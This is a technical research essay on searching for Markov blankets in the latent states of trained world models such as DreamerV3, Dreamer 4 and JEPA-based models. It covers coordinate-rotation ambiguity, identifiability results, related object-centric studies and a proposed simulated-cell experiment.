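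h₁(t + 1) = 0.6 h₁(t) − 0.8 h₂(t)

h₂(t + 1) = 0.8 h₁(t) + 0.6 h₂(t)

If the two variables start as independent Gaussians with variance 1, they stay that way at every later moment, because each variance remains 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 and the covariance remains 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. But neither is a separate part in any useful sense, since each one's next value depends heavily on the other. Steady-state statistics are therefore a poor guide to the parts of a model trained in this way.

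DreamerV3's noise comes from sampling its categorical variables, and Hafner and colleagues mix a 1% uniform probability into each variable's distribution so that no outcome can become certain. The samples are independent given the memory, as the theory requires if the elements are the categorical variables. This isn't enough if the elements are memory units, because the memory has no noise of its own and one categorical variable can affect many memory units at once, giving them shared shocks. We could remove the shocks by holding the sampled values fixed. But those values, the actions and the starting memory together determine every later memory, so every partition would again pass the test.

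Dreamer 4 starts each frame from independent random numbers, but the tokens exchange information during the four passes that turn those numbers into a frame. If chance decides whether a monster appears, all the tokens that depict it must reflect the same outcome, so they are statistically dependent even given the entire past.

It seems better to start the model from many different states and use the variation among them as the noise than to add a little independent noise to every unit. The house example showed that the answer can depend on how much noise each part receives, so if we added the noise, the result would partly reflect our choice. We should also report how we chose the starting states. DMBD can run on deterministic data, as it did on the Lorenz equations, but it assumes that its modeling errors for the inside and outside are independent, which may be false.

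### Which time step?

DMBD predicts each state from the one before. DreamerV3 fits this scheme because its recurrent memory and sampled categorical variables at time t, together with the action, determine the probabilities for the state at t + 1. In a transformer, the current frame's tokens aren't enough to determine the probabilities for the next frame.

Suppose a ball in a game rolls behind a wall and comes out three seconds later. In the real world, something has to carry the ball's motion through every moment, and a blanket can surround it. In a transformer world model, the tokens for the frames in which the ball is hidden need not contain any trace of it. The model can generate the ball's reappearance directly from the tokens that came before it disappeared, so there may be nothing in between for a blanket to surround. Hafner and colleagues say that Dreamer 4's consistency is limited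 to its 9.6 seconds of context, so a ball that stays hidden longer may not reappear.

We can define the state as the whole context, so that the system depends only on its present state. For Dreamer 4 in Minecraft, the context is 192 frames of 256 tokens each, or 49,152 tokens. At each step the oldest frame drops out, a new one arrives, and the other 191 move back one place, so more than 99% of the dynamics is copying. We could instead treat one location, with its whole recent history, as a single element. This brings the number of elements back to 256 but gives each one a very long list of measurements.

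The layers of a network form a second kind of time. Within one frame, information passes from layer to layer, and it can take several hops. Suppose token 1 influences token 2 in the first layer, and token 2 influences token 3 in the second layer. Neither layer links 1 to 3 directly, yet token 1 affects the prediction for token 3. Lei and colleagues count such routes with a matrix product. If A₁ and A₂ contain a 1 for each link in the first and second layers, and I is the identity matrix, then

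number of routes = (A₂ + I)(A₁ + I)

The identity is included because every token also keeps its own information from layer to layer. In the example, the entry for routes from token 1 to token 3 is 1. Token 2 looks like a boundary between tokens 1 and 3 over the layers, but there is no such boundary from one frame to the next. A zero in one layer's attention therefore doesn't imply a zero in the Jacobian of the whole step.

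We could treat layers as time steps and look for blankets across them. But each layer normally has different weights, whereas a physical law, like DMBD's matrix A, stays the same from one step to the next. Dreamer 4 also makes four passes through its layers for every frame, so a researcher has to say whether the "next" step is the next layer, pass or frame.

### Actions as a common cause

Actions come from outside the system that predicts the next state, and they can make things that don't affect each other move together. Suppose one joystick drives two toy cars, and each car's movement is the joystick signal plus its own noise. If the signal and both noise terms are independent with variance 1, the two movements have a correlation of 0.5 although the cars never interact. Holding the joystick signal fixed brings the correlation to zero.

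World models make this worse because the action usually affects every part of the latent state. In LeWorldModel, the action adjusts the activations at every layer of the predictor. In a driving model, the camera is on the car, so turning the steering wheel changes nearly every patch, and what was in one patch appears in another some distance away. The Jacobian will show a strong influence between those two patches. That influence is real in the model's predictions, but it comes from the camera's motion rather than from one object in the street acting on another.

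If an agent chooses its own actions, every part of the latent state can also affect the action, and the action can affect every part. Choosing actions at random removes the latent state's effect on the action. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used a random policy to collect data for their tests, mainly to cover a wide range of states. A blanket search could use the same kind of data, with the actions recorded and given to the algorithm as known inputs.

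### An object in the model, or a part of the model?

A search for parts inside a world model could target entities that the model represents, such as a ball or a monster, or components of the network, such as a group of units that performs some function. A blanket around an entity is not evidence of a blanket around a component, or vice versa.

A model that has learned a single film of a house with a thermostat could predict the film perfectly by storing the frame number, adding one at each step, and drawing the corresponding frame. The drawn frames show a room, a wall and the weather outside, and DMBD might correctly find the wall in them. But the latent state is a single number that can't be divided, so the model represents a thermostat without having any part that works like one.

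Components can also be separate without each representing a different object. If DreamerV3's eight memory blocks had separate inputs and no mixing, they would be separate components, but each could still encode some information about every object in the game.

Dreamer 4 is a real example of the difference. After training the world model, Hafner and colleagues add "agent tokens", from which the network computes its next action. The agent tokens receive information from all the other tokens but send none back, so they can affect the predicted world only through actions. The designers set this direct influence to exactly zero, so no threshold is needed to identify it. But every other token can feed directly into the agent tokens, so a blanket around the agent tokens would have to include all the others and leave nothing outside, as happened with the middle variable in the chain of five. The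 character that the agent controls in Minecraft is in the image tokens, along with the monsters. Anyone using a blanket search to find "the agent" in Dreamer 4 would have to specify whether they meant the agent tokens or the character.

A component may also extend beyond the latent state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed TD-MPC2's networks for estimating rewards and choosing actions, and planned using only the model's latent dynamics. The versions trained on images then did much worse at swinging up a pendulum or a pole on a cart. Some of what the full agent needed for these tasks was evidently in the removed networks, so searching only the latent dynamics would have missed it.

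A representation can couple things that are separate in the world. Kim describes the ideal latent state as a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state of the environment given everything observed so far. Suppose a ball is under one of two cups. The cups don't affect each other, but when the left one turns out to be empty, the probability that the ball is under the right one rises to 1. The numbers that encode the two cups change together because one observation is informative about both. A search might therefore group the cups into one object, even though the coupling comes from the model's uncertainty rather than from any interaction between the cups.

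*From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) makes a similar point about interpretability research in general, which it describes as "interpreting the *model*, not the *world*". It cites an experiment in which models learned to predict planetary orbits accurately without internalizing Newtonian mechanics. If a model can predict orbits without representing the force between the sun and a planet, it can presumably also predict an agent's behavior without representing what separates the agent from its surroundings, so its representation of the agent need not have the agent's causal boundary.

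To connect the two targets, we can change a candidate part of the latent state and see how the prediction changes. Tao and colleagues did something like this with groups of features in one of their driving models, and prevented simulated collisions in two selected scenes. This shows that the features affected the driving. To show that they also had a boundary, we would need to hold the supposed blanket fixed and check that changing the inside no longer affects the outside.

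The link would be closest in a model that is faithful in Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's sense, meaning that its latent state preserves the full state of the environment and evolves in step with it. Such a latent state would contain the environment's external, blanket and internal variables, but each variable might be a mixture of many hidden units. The zeros would appear only after someone had found the right way to unmix the variables.

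## Does the answer change when the latent space is rotated?

Yes, rotating a latent space can move, create or remove a Markov blanket without changing any of the model's predictions. This is the main technical obstacle to using blanket searches on world models, because the rotation that training produces is often arbitrary.

### One model, two blankets

Suppose a latent state has three numbers. A prime marks the next value:

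s′ = 0.9s + 0.1b + noise

b′ = 0.1s + 0.8b + 0.1z + noise

z′ = 0.1b + 0.5z + noise

The noise terms are Gaussian, independent and equally strong. Neither s nor z appears in the other's equation, so b is a blanket in the sense of sparse coupling. DMBD builds this sparse coupling into its matrix A.

Now replace s and z with their scaled sum and difference:

u = (s + z)/√2

v = (s − z)/√2

Apart from the sign of v, this turns the two axes by 45 degrees. Substituting gives

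v′ = 0.7v + 0.2u + noise

u′ = 0.2v + 0.7u + 0.141b + noise

b′ = 0.141u + 0.8b + noise

The first line has no b because b affects s and z equally, so its effect cancels in their difference. The new noises are still independent and equally strong, because rotation doesn't change a round Gaussian distribution. A network that stored u and v instead of s and z would make identical predictions if the layers that read from the latent state undid the rotation.

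But now u is between v and b. If v is the inside, then u is the blanket and the old blanket b is part of the outside.

A third set of coordinates has no couplings. The system's matrix is symmetric, so it has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors. Along these, the system splits into three separate modes, which each step multiplies by about 0.97, 0.76 and 0.47. The slowest-decaying mode is roughly 0.82s + 0.56b + 0.12z.

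| Coordinates | Direct influences | Blanket |
|---|---|---|
| s, b, z | s with b, b with z | b |
| v, u, b | v with u, u with b | u |
| Three modes | None | None needed |

Requiring steady-state independence doesn't tell us which coordinates to use. If we make a continuous-time version by subtracting 1 from each diagonal entry, the matrix in every row of the table is symmetric, so b is an exact steady-state blanket in the first set of coordinates and u is one in the second. Choosing the simplest description doesn't help either, because that is the third, in which nothing interacts.

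### A blanket for every direction

The example started with a blanket, but a rotation can also produce one where there was none. Here every variable influences every other:

x₁′ = 0.5x₁ + 0.06x₂ + 0.08x₃ + noise

x₂′ = 0.06x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.1x₃ + noise

x₃′ = 0.08x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.5x₃ + noise

All that x₁ receives from the other two is the sum 0.06x₂ + 0.08x₃. So we can make that sum a coordinate, p = 0.6x₂ + 0.8x₃, and take q = 0.8x₂ − 0.6x₃ as the direction perpendicular to it:

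x₁′ = 0.5x₁ + 0.1p + noise

p′ = 0.1x₁ + 0.596p + 0.028q + noise

q′ = 0.028p + 0.404q + noise

Now p is a blanket between x₁ and q.

The same trick works with more variables. After finding p, we look for the combination of the remaining variables that influences p, make it the next coordinate, and continue. The result is a chain in which each coordinate directly influences only its neighbors. The matrix of such a chain is called tridiagonal, because its nonzero entries lie on the main diagonal and the two diagonals next to it. *Matrix Decomposition and Applications* (2022) gives the general theorem that a rotation can make any symmetric matrix tridiagonal. Householder's and Lanczos's methods are the standard ways to compute the rotation, and Lanczos's can start from any direction. With four or more coordinates, we can call the first the inside, the next two the blanket and the rest the outside.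 No blanket coordinate then takes input from both the inside and the outside, so this blanket has path independence too.

Most trained networks don't have symmetric dynamics, so a rotation usually can't turn their dynamics into a chain. It can still remove the long-range influences in one direction along the chain, but usually not in both. Pati's *Unitary Tridiagonalisation in M(4, C)* proves that the complex-number counterpart of a rotation can make every matrix up to 4 by 4 tridiagonal, and cites counterexamples for larger sizes. For real matrices, success must be rare from five dimensions on, because a rotation has fewer adjustable angles than the number of zeros a tridiagonal matrix needs. In five dimensions, there are 10 angles and 12 required zeros.

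A blanket needs far fewer zero couplings than a chain, which is a problem for the search because any direction in the latent space can be given a blanket. Whichever direction z we choose as the inside, it receives one weighted sum of the other coordinates and sends its influence along one direction. If we put those two directions in the blanket, everything perpendicular to them and to z has no direct coupling with z. Adding the weighted sum that drives the coordinate z acts on splits the blanket into sensory and active parts and gives it path independence. This is Friston's 2013 rule of parents, children and co-parents, applied after a rotation.

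So in a linear model with equal Gaussian noises and at least five latent dimensions, *every* direction is the inside of a blanket with at most three dimensions. In a latent vector of 192 numbers, this leaves at least 188 dimensions outside. If the noises are unequal or correlated, we can first rescale the latent space to make them equal. This follows from elementary linear algebra and is not a published result about DMBD.

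The argument applies to a single matrix, but the Jacobian of a nonlinear model changes from state to state, and one rotation has to produce the zeros in every Jacobian. Each new Jacobian can add two more directions to the blanket, so in 192 dimensions, 96 sufficiently different Jacobians would leave no directions for an outside. It is therefore hard to get a small blanket that holds across many different Jacobians just by choosing coordinates. A small blanket that holds for a single linear fit, which is what DMBD makes, means very little.

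### Why simulations don't have this problem

In Newton's cradle, DMBD labels individual balls. It can label ball 1 as inside and ball 5 as outside, but it can't label "the sum of the positions of balls 1 and 5", because no element has that measurement. The list of elements rules out nearly all of the rotations above before the algorithm starts.

The model still allows some harmless changes of coordinates in the macroscopic state x. If the boundary has four hidden dimensions, we can mix them with one another and adjust the matrices to match. But mixing a boundary dimension with an internal one would break the rule that a ball labeled as boundary depends only on b.

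When someone runs DMBD on a latent vector and treats each hidden unit as an element, those elements may be an accident of training. A second training run could produce the same latent space rotated by 45 degrees. DMBD would then receive different elements and could return different objects, even though both networks make the same predictions.

### Which latent spaces have preferred coordinates?

A latent space has preferred coordinates if the network treats those coordinates differently from mixtures of them. The simplest cause is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. For example, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first change to the scaled sum and difference, which are zero and a positive number, ReLU leaves both unchanged, and changing back gives (1, −1). Rotating the coordinates before applying the function therefore changes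 what the network computes. DreamerV3's memory has preferred coordinates for a similar reason, because each memory unit has its own gates that control how much of its old value it keeps.

DreamerV3's categorical variables restrict rotation even more. The network represents each one as a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and only rotations that reorder the entries preserve that form.

A slot-based model fixes the boundaries between slots but not the axes within them. The network applies the same weights to every slot, so it can't compensate for mixing slot 1 with slot 2, but it can easily compensate for rotating the numbers inside every slot in the same way. Fixed boundaries between slots are enough for a search that labels whole slots, and the same is true of patch tokens.

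The single latent vector in a JEPA such as LeWorldModel is the hardest case, because a rotation changes neither how predictable the vectors are nor their Gaussian distribution, which has the same variance in every direction. If the layers on both sides of the vector are linear, their weights can compensate exactly for the rotation. A JEPA trained to keep most of its units at zero is an exception, because a rotation would make nearly all of them nonzero.

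Preferred coordinates make a search repeatable, but they aren't necessarily the right ones. For example, DreamerV3's gates act on individual units whether or not any unit represents a single physical quantity.

### What a prediction objective can recover

Identifiability theory studies when fitting the data guarantees that a model's latent variables match the true ones, and up to what transformations. A blanket search still works if the variables are reordered or rescaled, because the zeros in the Jacobian remain zeros. It fails if an unknown rotation remains, because rotation mixes the variables and generally makes those entries nonzero.

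Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove that a rotation is exactly what one popular recipe leaves over. LeJEPA, on which LeWorldModel builds, trains an encoder to give similar vectors to successive observations while keeping the vectors Gaussian. The theorem assumes a world in which each true variable follows

next value = ρ × present value + √(1 − ρ²) × noise

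with the same ρ for all of them. If ρ is 0.9, a linear function of the variables has a correlation of at most 0.9 from one step to the next, a purely quadratic one 0.81 and a purely cubic one 0.73. Any nonlinear distortion therefore makes the vectors less predictable, so the best encoder is linear. Since its outputs must also be uncorrelated and equally variable, it can only be a rotation of the truth, possibly with a reflection. Klindt and colleagues also show that, within a wider class of worlds with independent variables, this guarantee holds only if the variables are Gaussian.

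The variables in this world never influence one another. Its dynamics matrix is ρ times the identity, which has the same zeros after every rotation, so there are no interacting parts to recover. The theorem doesn't apply to the s, b, z example, whose three modes have step-to-step correlations of about 0.97, 0.76 and 0.47. A suitable quadratic function of the slowest mode has a correlation of 0.94, and a cubic one 0.91, both higher than the second mode's. An encoder that only had to keep its three outputs uncorrelated would therefore do best by storing three functions of the slowest mode and discarding the other two modes. LeJEPA's stricter requirement of a Gaussian shape rules out this particular shortcut, but the theorem doesn't guarantee what the encoder does instead.

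Coupled variables cause a second problem. In the same example, s and b have a long-run correlation of 0.72 because they influence each other. An encoder whose outputs must be uncorrelated can't have s as one output and b as another. Training it this way therefore excludes the coordinates in which the blanket is visible, and rotating the outputs afterward can't recover them.

Good planning isn't evidence about coordinates either. Klindt and colleagues prove that planning in a rotated latent space gives the same actions at the same cost, as long as the cost doesn't depend on the rotation. The same is true of faithfulness as Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider define it. Any invertible change of coordinates preserves faithfulness when applied to both the encoder and the predictor, so a perfectly faithful model could still have its blankets in the wrong place.

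### Using the images to choose a rotation

*DSReg* removes the leftover rotation by searching for the rotation with the fewest links between latent variables and observations. Suppose s affects pixels 1 and 2, b affects pixels 2 and 3, and z affects pixel 4, for a total of five links. After the 45-degree rotation, u and v each affect pixels 1, 2 and 4, which raises the total to eight. DSReg calls the set of observations a variable affects the variable's footprint. The theorem guarantees that the rotation with the fewest links recovers the true variables, up to order and sign, if no two footprints are identical and the effects don't cancel by coincidence.

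DSReg is attractive for a blanket search because it determines the coordinates from the images, without using the dynamics. The couplings can then be tested separately. If we instead chose the rotation that gave the most zeros in the Jacobian, we couldn't count those zeros as a discovery.

DSReg estimates the links by local regressions around many sample points, then minimizes the sum of the links' absolute sizes. On encoders trained from images, it did as well as a rotation fitted using the true variables. Principal component analysis and two other standard methods, which use only the latent vectors, left the variables mixed. When two variables had identical footprints, DSReg recovered the plane they span but couldn't separate them, as the theory predicts. All the tests used simulated or rendered data.

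The theorem may not apply well to moving objects, because a footprint includes every pixel that a variable affects in any state with nonzero probability. If two balls can each roll anywhere in the picture, both footprints are the whole picture. The practical version might still separate the balls, because it adds up links at individual moments, when they are in different places. However, it searches only over rotations, so it can't recover correlated variables such as s and b from a representation that training has made uncorrelated.

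### Using actions and sparse mechanisms

Changing the dynamics can also reveal a wrong rotation, because noises that were independent in the rotated coordinates can become correlated. Suppose pressing a button doubles the variance of the noise in s without affecting z. The noises in s and z are still independent, but the noises in the rotated coordinates u and v now have a correlation of 1/3.

Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, turn this idea into a theorem for JEPAs. Unlike LeJEPA's theorem, it allows each variable to depend on several others at the previous step, so the world can contain blankets. An encoder that reaches the best possible score recovers every variable up to order and a one-dimensional, invertible rescaling. The main assumptions are:

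- The observation contains the complete state.
- The noises are independent.
- For d variables, there are at least 2d + 1 actions that change the dynamics in sufficiently different ways.

Five numbers describe CartPole, so 2d + 1 is 11. Getting that many actions may be easy, but making them "sufficiently different" is demanding. In the Gaussian version that Liu and colleagues implement, the actions have to change the size of the noises as well as the average motion, so a joystick that changes only the average motion doesn't qualify.

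Their model, A-JEPA, does well on artificial data that meet the assumptions. Its score, the average correlation after matching each learned variable with a true one, is 0.86 with five distinct actions and 0.96 with fifty. Removing parts of the observation lowers the score from 0.96 to 0.53. The visual tests show that good decoding can be misleading. On one task, a nonlinear decoder recovered the state almost perfectly from the latents of PLDM, a different JEPA, with an R² of 0.989, but PLDM's matched correlation was only 0.485. The latents contained nearly all the information about the state, but their individual coordinates did not correspond well to the true variables.

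Finding a blanket also requires knowing which of the recovered variables influence which. A-JEPA's best score for this was about 0.70, where 1 means that it found all the true links and no false ones. Most of the links it reported were real, but it missed a fair number. Missed links are the worse error for a blanket search because each one is a false zero, and a few false zeros between inside and outside are enough to make us report a blanket that doesn't exist.

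Sparse dynamics can also help fix the coordinates. Sébastien Lachapelle and colleagues introduced this principle, called mechanism sparsity, in 2022. Their method learns the latent variables together with a graph of influences, and penalizes every link. If the true graph is sparse in the right pattern, the method recovers the variables up to order and rescaling. *DSReg* notes that such results also require the Jacobian to vary enough between samples. The s, b, z example fails this condition because its Jacobian is a constant matrix. A penalty on links would therefore favor the three separate modes and remove the interactions we wanted to find.

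| Method | What remains undetermined | Can the true variables influence each other? | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA, by the theorem of Klindt and colleagues | Rotation or reflection | No | Gaussian variables that all persist equally |
| *DSReg* | Order and sign | Only if they stay uncorrelated | Rotation as the only leftover; different footprints |
| Mechanism sparsity | Order and rescaling | Yes | Suitable sparse graph; varying dynamics |
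| A-JEPA | Order and rescaling | Yes | 2d + 1 sufficiently different actions |

### Do two training runs agree?

These theorems describe ideal solutions, which real training may not reach. *world2vec* (Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz et al., 2026) measured how closely independent training runs agree on Pendulum, Reacher and CartPole. It fitted a linear map plus offset from one run's latent vectors to another's and computed how much of the variance the fit explained.

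| Model | Agreement between runs | Accuracy of latent predictions one second ahead |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 43.4% | 52.3% |
| TD-MPC2 | 87.5% | 15.5% |
| LeWorldModel | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| world2vec, version with the highest prediction accuracy | 95.5% | 97.7% |

The second column also reports explained variance, this time for predicted latent states against the ones the encoder later produced. world2vec does much better on this measure because it learns rates of change and trains on predictions 10 to 40 steps ahead.

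The comparison behind LeWorldModel's 99.5% allows any linear map, including every rotation, so two runs could score 100% without having a single coordinate in common. The score is therefore weak evidence that a blanket search would give the same answer in both runs. DreamerV3's low score is more informative, because if the best linear map can't make two runs agree, reordering and rescaling their numbers can't either. Its memory units have preferred coordinates, and those coordinates apparently differ from run to run.

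world2vec seems the best of these models to search, because its latent dynamics track the real ones. Its main version has 32 latent numbers, though, for environments that three to six numbers describe fully. The spare dimensions create another ambiguity. If two latent numbers are always equal, "h₁ depends on h₁" and "h₁ depends on h₂" give the same predictions, so the data can't determine which entry of the Jacobian should be zero. Schmidt and colleagues also offer a version that writes the dynamics as a short list of polynomial terms, which would make the couplings easier to read but wouldn't by itself remove this ambiguity.

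### Searching for subspaces instead of coordinates

Another option is to search for subspaces instead of coordinates. A plane through the latent space, for example, stays the same whichever axes we use to describe it. In *Dynamical independence*, Barnett and Seth (2023) propose such a search for large-scale processes that each behave like a dynamical system "in its own right". One of their examples is a flock of starlings, which appears to move as a single thing.

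Let X be the full system and Y a summary of it with fewer dimensions. Y is dynamically independent if, once we know Y's own past, the past of X doesn't help to predict Y. Barnett and Seth measure the departure from this ideal with transfer entropy:

T(X → Y) = I(next Y ; past of X | past of Y)

The right-hand side is the information that the full past adds to the summary's own past. It is zero when Y is self-contained, and it doesn't change under any invertible change of coordinates for X or Y. In the running example, each of the three modes scores zero. The variable s scores about 0.02 bits per step, because the past of b and z helps predict it.

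For linear systems, one method searches over all subspaces of a given size and keeps those with the lowest score. The test system had nine variables in three modules, {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}. The first module influences the second, and the second influences the third. With 100 random starts for each size from 1 to 8, the search found exactly two subspaces with a score of zero, {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}.

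It didn't give zero for the second or third module alone, because both receive influences from elsewhere. Dynamical independence therefore can't replace a blanket search. For example, a cell takes in nutrients and responds to its surroundings, so neither its interior nor the whole cell is self-contained. A method that looks for processes needing no outside input will miss most things that exchange anything across a boundary.

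*Software in the natural world* (2024) points out that pure noise, which has no structure, also qualifies as dynamically independent if nothing else predicts it. Barnett and Seth accept this because it is useful to know that a system contains a random component, which we can then set aside.

Applying the measure to world models would also raise practical problems. Barnett and Seth could handle about 20 variables in under a day on a workstation without their shortcut for speeding up the search, and they expected to reach about 100 with it. The measure also breaks down for deterministic systems with continuous states, such as LeWorldModel's predictor. For these, Barnett and Seth suggest adding noise and studying what happens as the noise shrinks to zero.

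We could try to adapt the measure to blankets by looking for two subspaces, an inside and a blanket, instead of one self-contained subspace. Once we know the pasts of both, the rest of the system should add nothing to the prediction of the inside. Barnett and Seth allow conditioning on an environment, but we have to specify that environment first. If the search can choose both subspaces freely in a linear model, the earlier construction gives any direction we pick as the inside a perfect score, with a blanket of at most two dimensions. The search no longer depends on the coordinates, but it can't distinguish a cell from an arbitrary mixture of numbers.

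## Has anyone found blankets in a trained world model, and how could it be tested?

Nobody appears to have published a search for Markov blankets in the latent state of a trained world model, either with Beck and Ramstead's DMBD algorithm or with the particular partitions used in FEP work. Possati's program seems to be the only published follow-up to DMBD, and he ran it on simulated cups, not on a neural network.

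A small study may still exist, most likely in the proceedings of an active inference or artificial life workshop, since workshop papers are easy to miss. For example, the *6th International Workshop on Active Inference* (IWAI, 2025) was meant to explore combinations of active inference and deep learning.

Some researchers have built a similar partition into a network's design. *Self-orthogonalizing attractor neural networks emerging from the free energy principle* (2025) starts with a particular partition and splits the inside of one particle into smaller, overlapping particles, each of which can be external to another. Because the derivation assumes the partition, the resulting network is not evidence that a search would have found it. In *Perspective Latents as an Architectural Condition for Causal Emergence*, Pae applied an information measure to an active inference agent, but the agent's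 architecture had also separated its fast latent for perception from its slow global latent in advance.

### Networks that start with objects

*Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) defines something very close to a blanket around an object. Its world model, C-JEPA, receives slots from a separate pretrained, frozen network. During training, some objects' slots are hidden for the whole recent history except the first frame, which is kept to identify the missing object. The model has to fill in the hidden slots from the remaining objects and predict the future.

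They call the smallest set of visible variables that is enough for this task the object's influence neighborhood. If z_i is the hidden slot at one moment and V is everything visible, the neighborhood N is the smallest part of V for which

p(z_i | V) = p(z_i | N)

This is the definition of a Markov boundary, applied to a shorter list of variables. The object's own past would normally be in its blanket, but here it is hidden. The neighborhood can also include things that never touch the object. If an unseen hand moves two balls together, each ball helps predict the other, so each can be in the other's neighborhood. Nam and colleagues accept this and describe neighborhoods as sets useful for prediction, not as estimates of true causes.

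Hiding up to four of the seven object slots raised the model's accuracy on counterfactual questions about videos of colliding objects from 47.7% to 68.8%. With a different slot encoder, hiding two slots raised it from 41.1% to 60.2%, but hiding four lowered it to 34.1%. In a task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block, C-JEPA succeeded 88.7% of the time, compared with 91.3% for a patch-based model that used about 100 times as many input numbers. The gains from hiding slots suggest that C-JEPA learned to use relations between objects. Nam and colleagues leave it to future work, on data with known causal graphs, to check whether its neighborhoods are correct.

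In *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Nishimoto and Matsubara (2026) trained an agent called STICA, whose world model is a transformer over slots. STICA learns its slots from its own experience, without labels or pretraining. The networks that choose actions and estimate their value assign each slot a probability that it matters for the decision. Nishimoto and Matsubara call this causality, but explain that they mean dependency between tokens, not causality in the sense of causal inference.

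STICA's scores separate relevant objects from irrelevant ones, but they don't show which objects are inside the agent, since a goal across the room can be highly relevant without being part of it. The table of allowed influences is also fixed in advance, and STICA learns only which slots count as relevant. A search of the slots might miss the agent, because a separate background vector is meant to hold everything static, including the agent's body.

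SPARTAN, the sparse transformer of Lei and colleagues, learns which objects influence which. For each pair of object tokens, the network computes a probability and uses it to randomly sample whether information may pass. Training minimizes the expected number of routes between tokens while keeping predictions as accurate as those of a fully connected model. This is a sensible way to find pairs with no influence, since training removes a link only if the model can predict about as well without it. It could still remove the link for a weak but real influence if doing so barely reduces accuracy.

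Lei and colleagues compared SPARTAN's links with the true interactions, so they tested the couplings a blanket search depends on. They did not group the objects into inside, blanket and outside. That would be an easy next step, but the groups could change with every collision because SPARTAN's links come and go as objects meet and separate.

### Hidden factors in separate subspaces

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that a network can learn separate parts without being given them. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, they trained small transformers to predict sequences of symbols generated by five hidden processes, called factors. Three factors had three possible outputs each and the other two had four, giving 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 combinations. Each combination had its own symbol, and the symbol itself did not indicate which five outputs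 it stood for.

To predict well, the network has to keep track of what the symbols so far imply about the hidden factors. For a factor with three hidden states, this takes two numbers, because the three probabilities add up to 1. Tracking all five factors separately takes 10 numbers. Tracking the probability of every combination of their states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242. The network had room for about half of these 242 numbers, and larger networks with room for all of them gave similar results.

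When the factors ran independently, training reduced the network's activity to about 10 dimensions, which accounted for 95% of its variance. A network that tracked every combination would have needed 135 dimensions to reach 95%. Each factor had its own subspace, at right angles to the others. Rotating the latent space would preserve both the number of dimensions and the right angles, so this result doesn't depend on the coordinates that training happened to produce.

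The theory behind the experiment is close to path independence. Tracking the factors separately loses no information if they evolve independently given the observed symbols. The history of symbols is then the blanket between one factor, the inside, and another, the outside. In one version of the experiment, each factor's behavior depended on the *outputs* of the factors before it in a chain. The factors then influenced each other only through the symbols, as a blanket allows, and the network still stored them separately. The symbols would not have formed a blanket if each had been the sum of the outputs, because the symbol would then have been a collider.

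Shai and colleagues tested how many dimensions the network used and how it arranged them, but not whether changing one subspace affects another. They located each factor's subspace by fitting the network's activity to the known factors, whereas a blanket search would have to find subspaces without knowing the factors.

They also found that when the factors were *not* independent given the symbols, the networks still learned separate subspaces early in training, which made them somewhat less accurate, and only later added dimensions to represent the dependence. A partly trained world model may therefore represent two things as separate although they are coupled in its environment, so a blanket found in the model may not exist in the environment.

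### A label's blanket, and a robot's background

Yin, Wang and colleagues, in *Integrating Markov Blanket Discovery into Causal Representation Learning for Domain Generalization*, search for a blanket among learned latents, but in still images. The inside is a label that the user supplies, such as which digit the image shows. A network first learns a set of latents that are identifiable under certain assumptions. For each latent Z_i, the method then estimates

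I(Z_i ; label | all other latents)

which is the information Z_i adds about the label once we know the others. If the result is below a threshold, the latent is left out of the blanket. A second pass checks the remaining latents and puts back any that it needs. The second pass matters if two latents are copies of each other, because neither adds anything to the other and the first pass would discard both. The number of tests grows only in proportion to the number of latents, which would be useful in a large world model.

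Yin and colleagues tried this on images of digits in which color was a misleading clue. Ordinary training gave 85.7% accuracy on familiar images but only 10.3% when the relation between color and label changed. A predictor that used the blanket scored 76.4% on familiar images and 74.1% on the changed ones. A predictor that used only the label's parents scored 69.8% on the changed images.

A useful blanket may not be the correct one, though. Yin and colleagues chose a threshold at which the blanket included all the parents, and a different threshold could give a different blanket. Their encoder also receives the true label along with the image when it computes the latents for the search, so it could copy information about the label into latents that would otherwise have little to do with the label.

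*Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest existing experiment to a test for leaks. It studies networks that infer an agent's actions from video. When the researchers replaced the background behind a simulated agent and kept its pose the same, the features of an earlier model, LAOM, changed by up to 38% of the difference between two random frames. They trained their own model to store a compact description of the agent. They also froze the motion of either the agent or the background and measured how much the inferred action changed. The background accounted for 9% of the total effect in their model, compared with 40% in LAOM. They changed the images rather than the latents and didn't hold a blanket fixed, but their way of measuring a leak would also work for blankets.

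| Work | Discovered or built in? | Did anyone test a boundary? |
|---|---|---|
| Nam and colleagues | A frozen encoder supplies the objects | No, they define neighborhoods but don't check them |
| Nishimoto and Matsubara | Slots are built in, their contents and relevance are learned | No, the scores measure relevance to a decision |
| Lei and colleagues | Objects are given, links are learned | They checked the links but not a blanket |
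| Shai and colleagues | Separate subspaces are learned | No, they tested the dimensions and angles |
| Yin and colleagues | The label is given, its blanket is discovered | Yes, with independence tests, but without dynamics |
| Xie and colleagues | Training encourages the separation | They tested for leaks without holding a blanket fixed |

### A proposed experiment

The rest of this section proposes a test that nobody has carried out. We would train world models on videos of an object with a known boundary, then check whether a blanket detector can find that boundary in the models.

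It would be better to start with a simpler cell and use Particle Lenia later as a harder test, even though Beck and Ramstead have already run DMBD on Particle Lenia. Its rules don't define which particles belong to the membrane, so people would have to judge which labels are correct. Its particles also act on each other at a distance, so a particle in the nucleus may directly affect one outside the cell.

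The simpler cell could have 20 particles in four groups: eight outside, five in an outer membrane, four in an inner membrane and three in the core. Particles exert forces only within their own group and on the next group in this order, and each receives independent noise. The two membrane layers form the blanket. No membrane particle receives input from both the core and the outside, so the cell meets the condition for path independence. The cell should drift across the picture so that its boundary moves.

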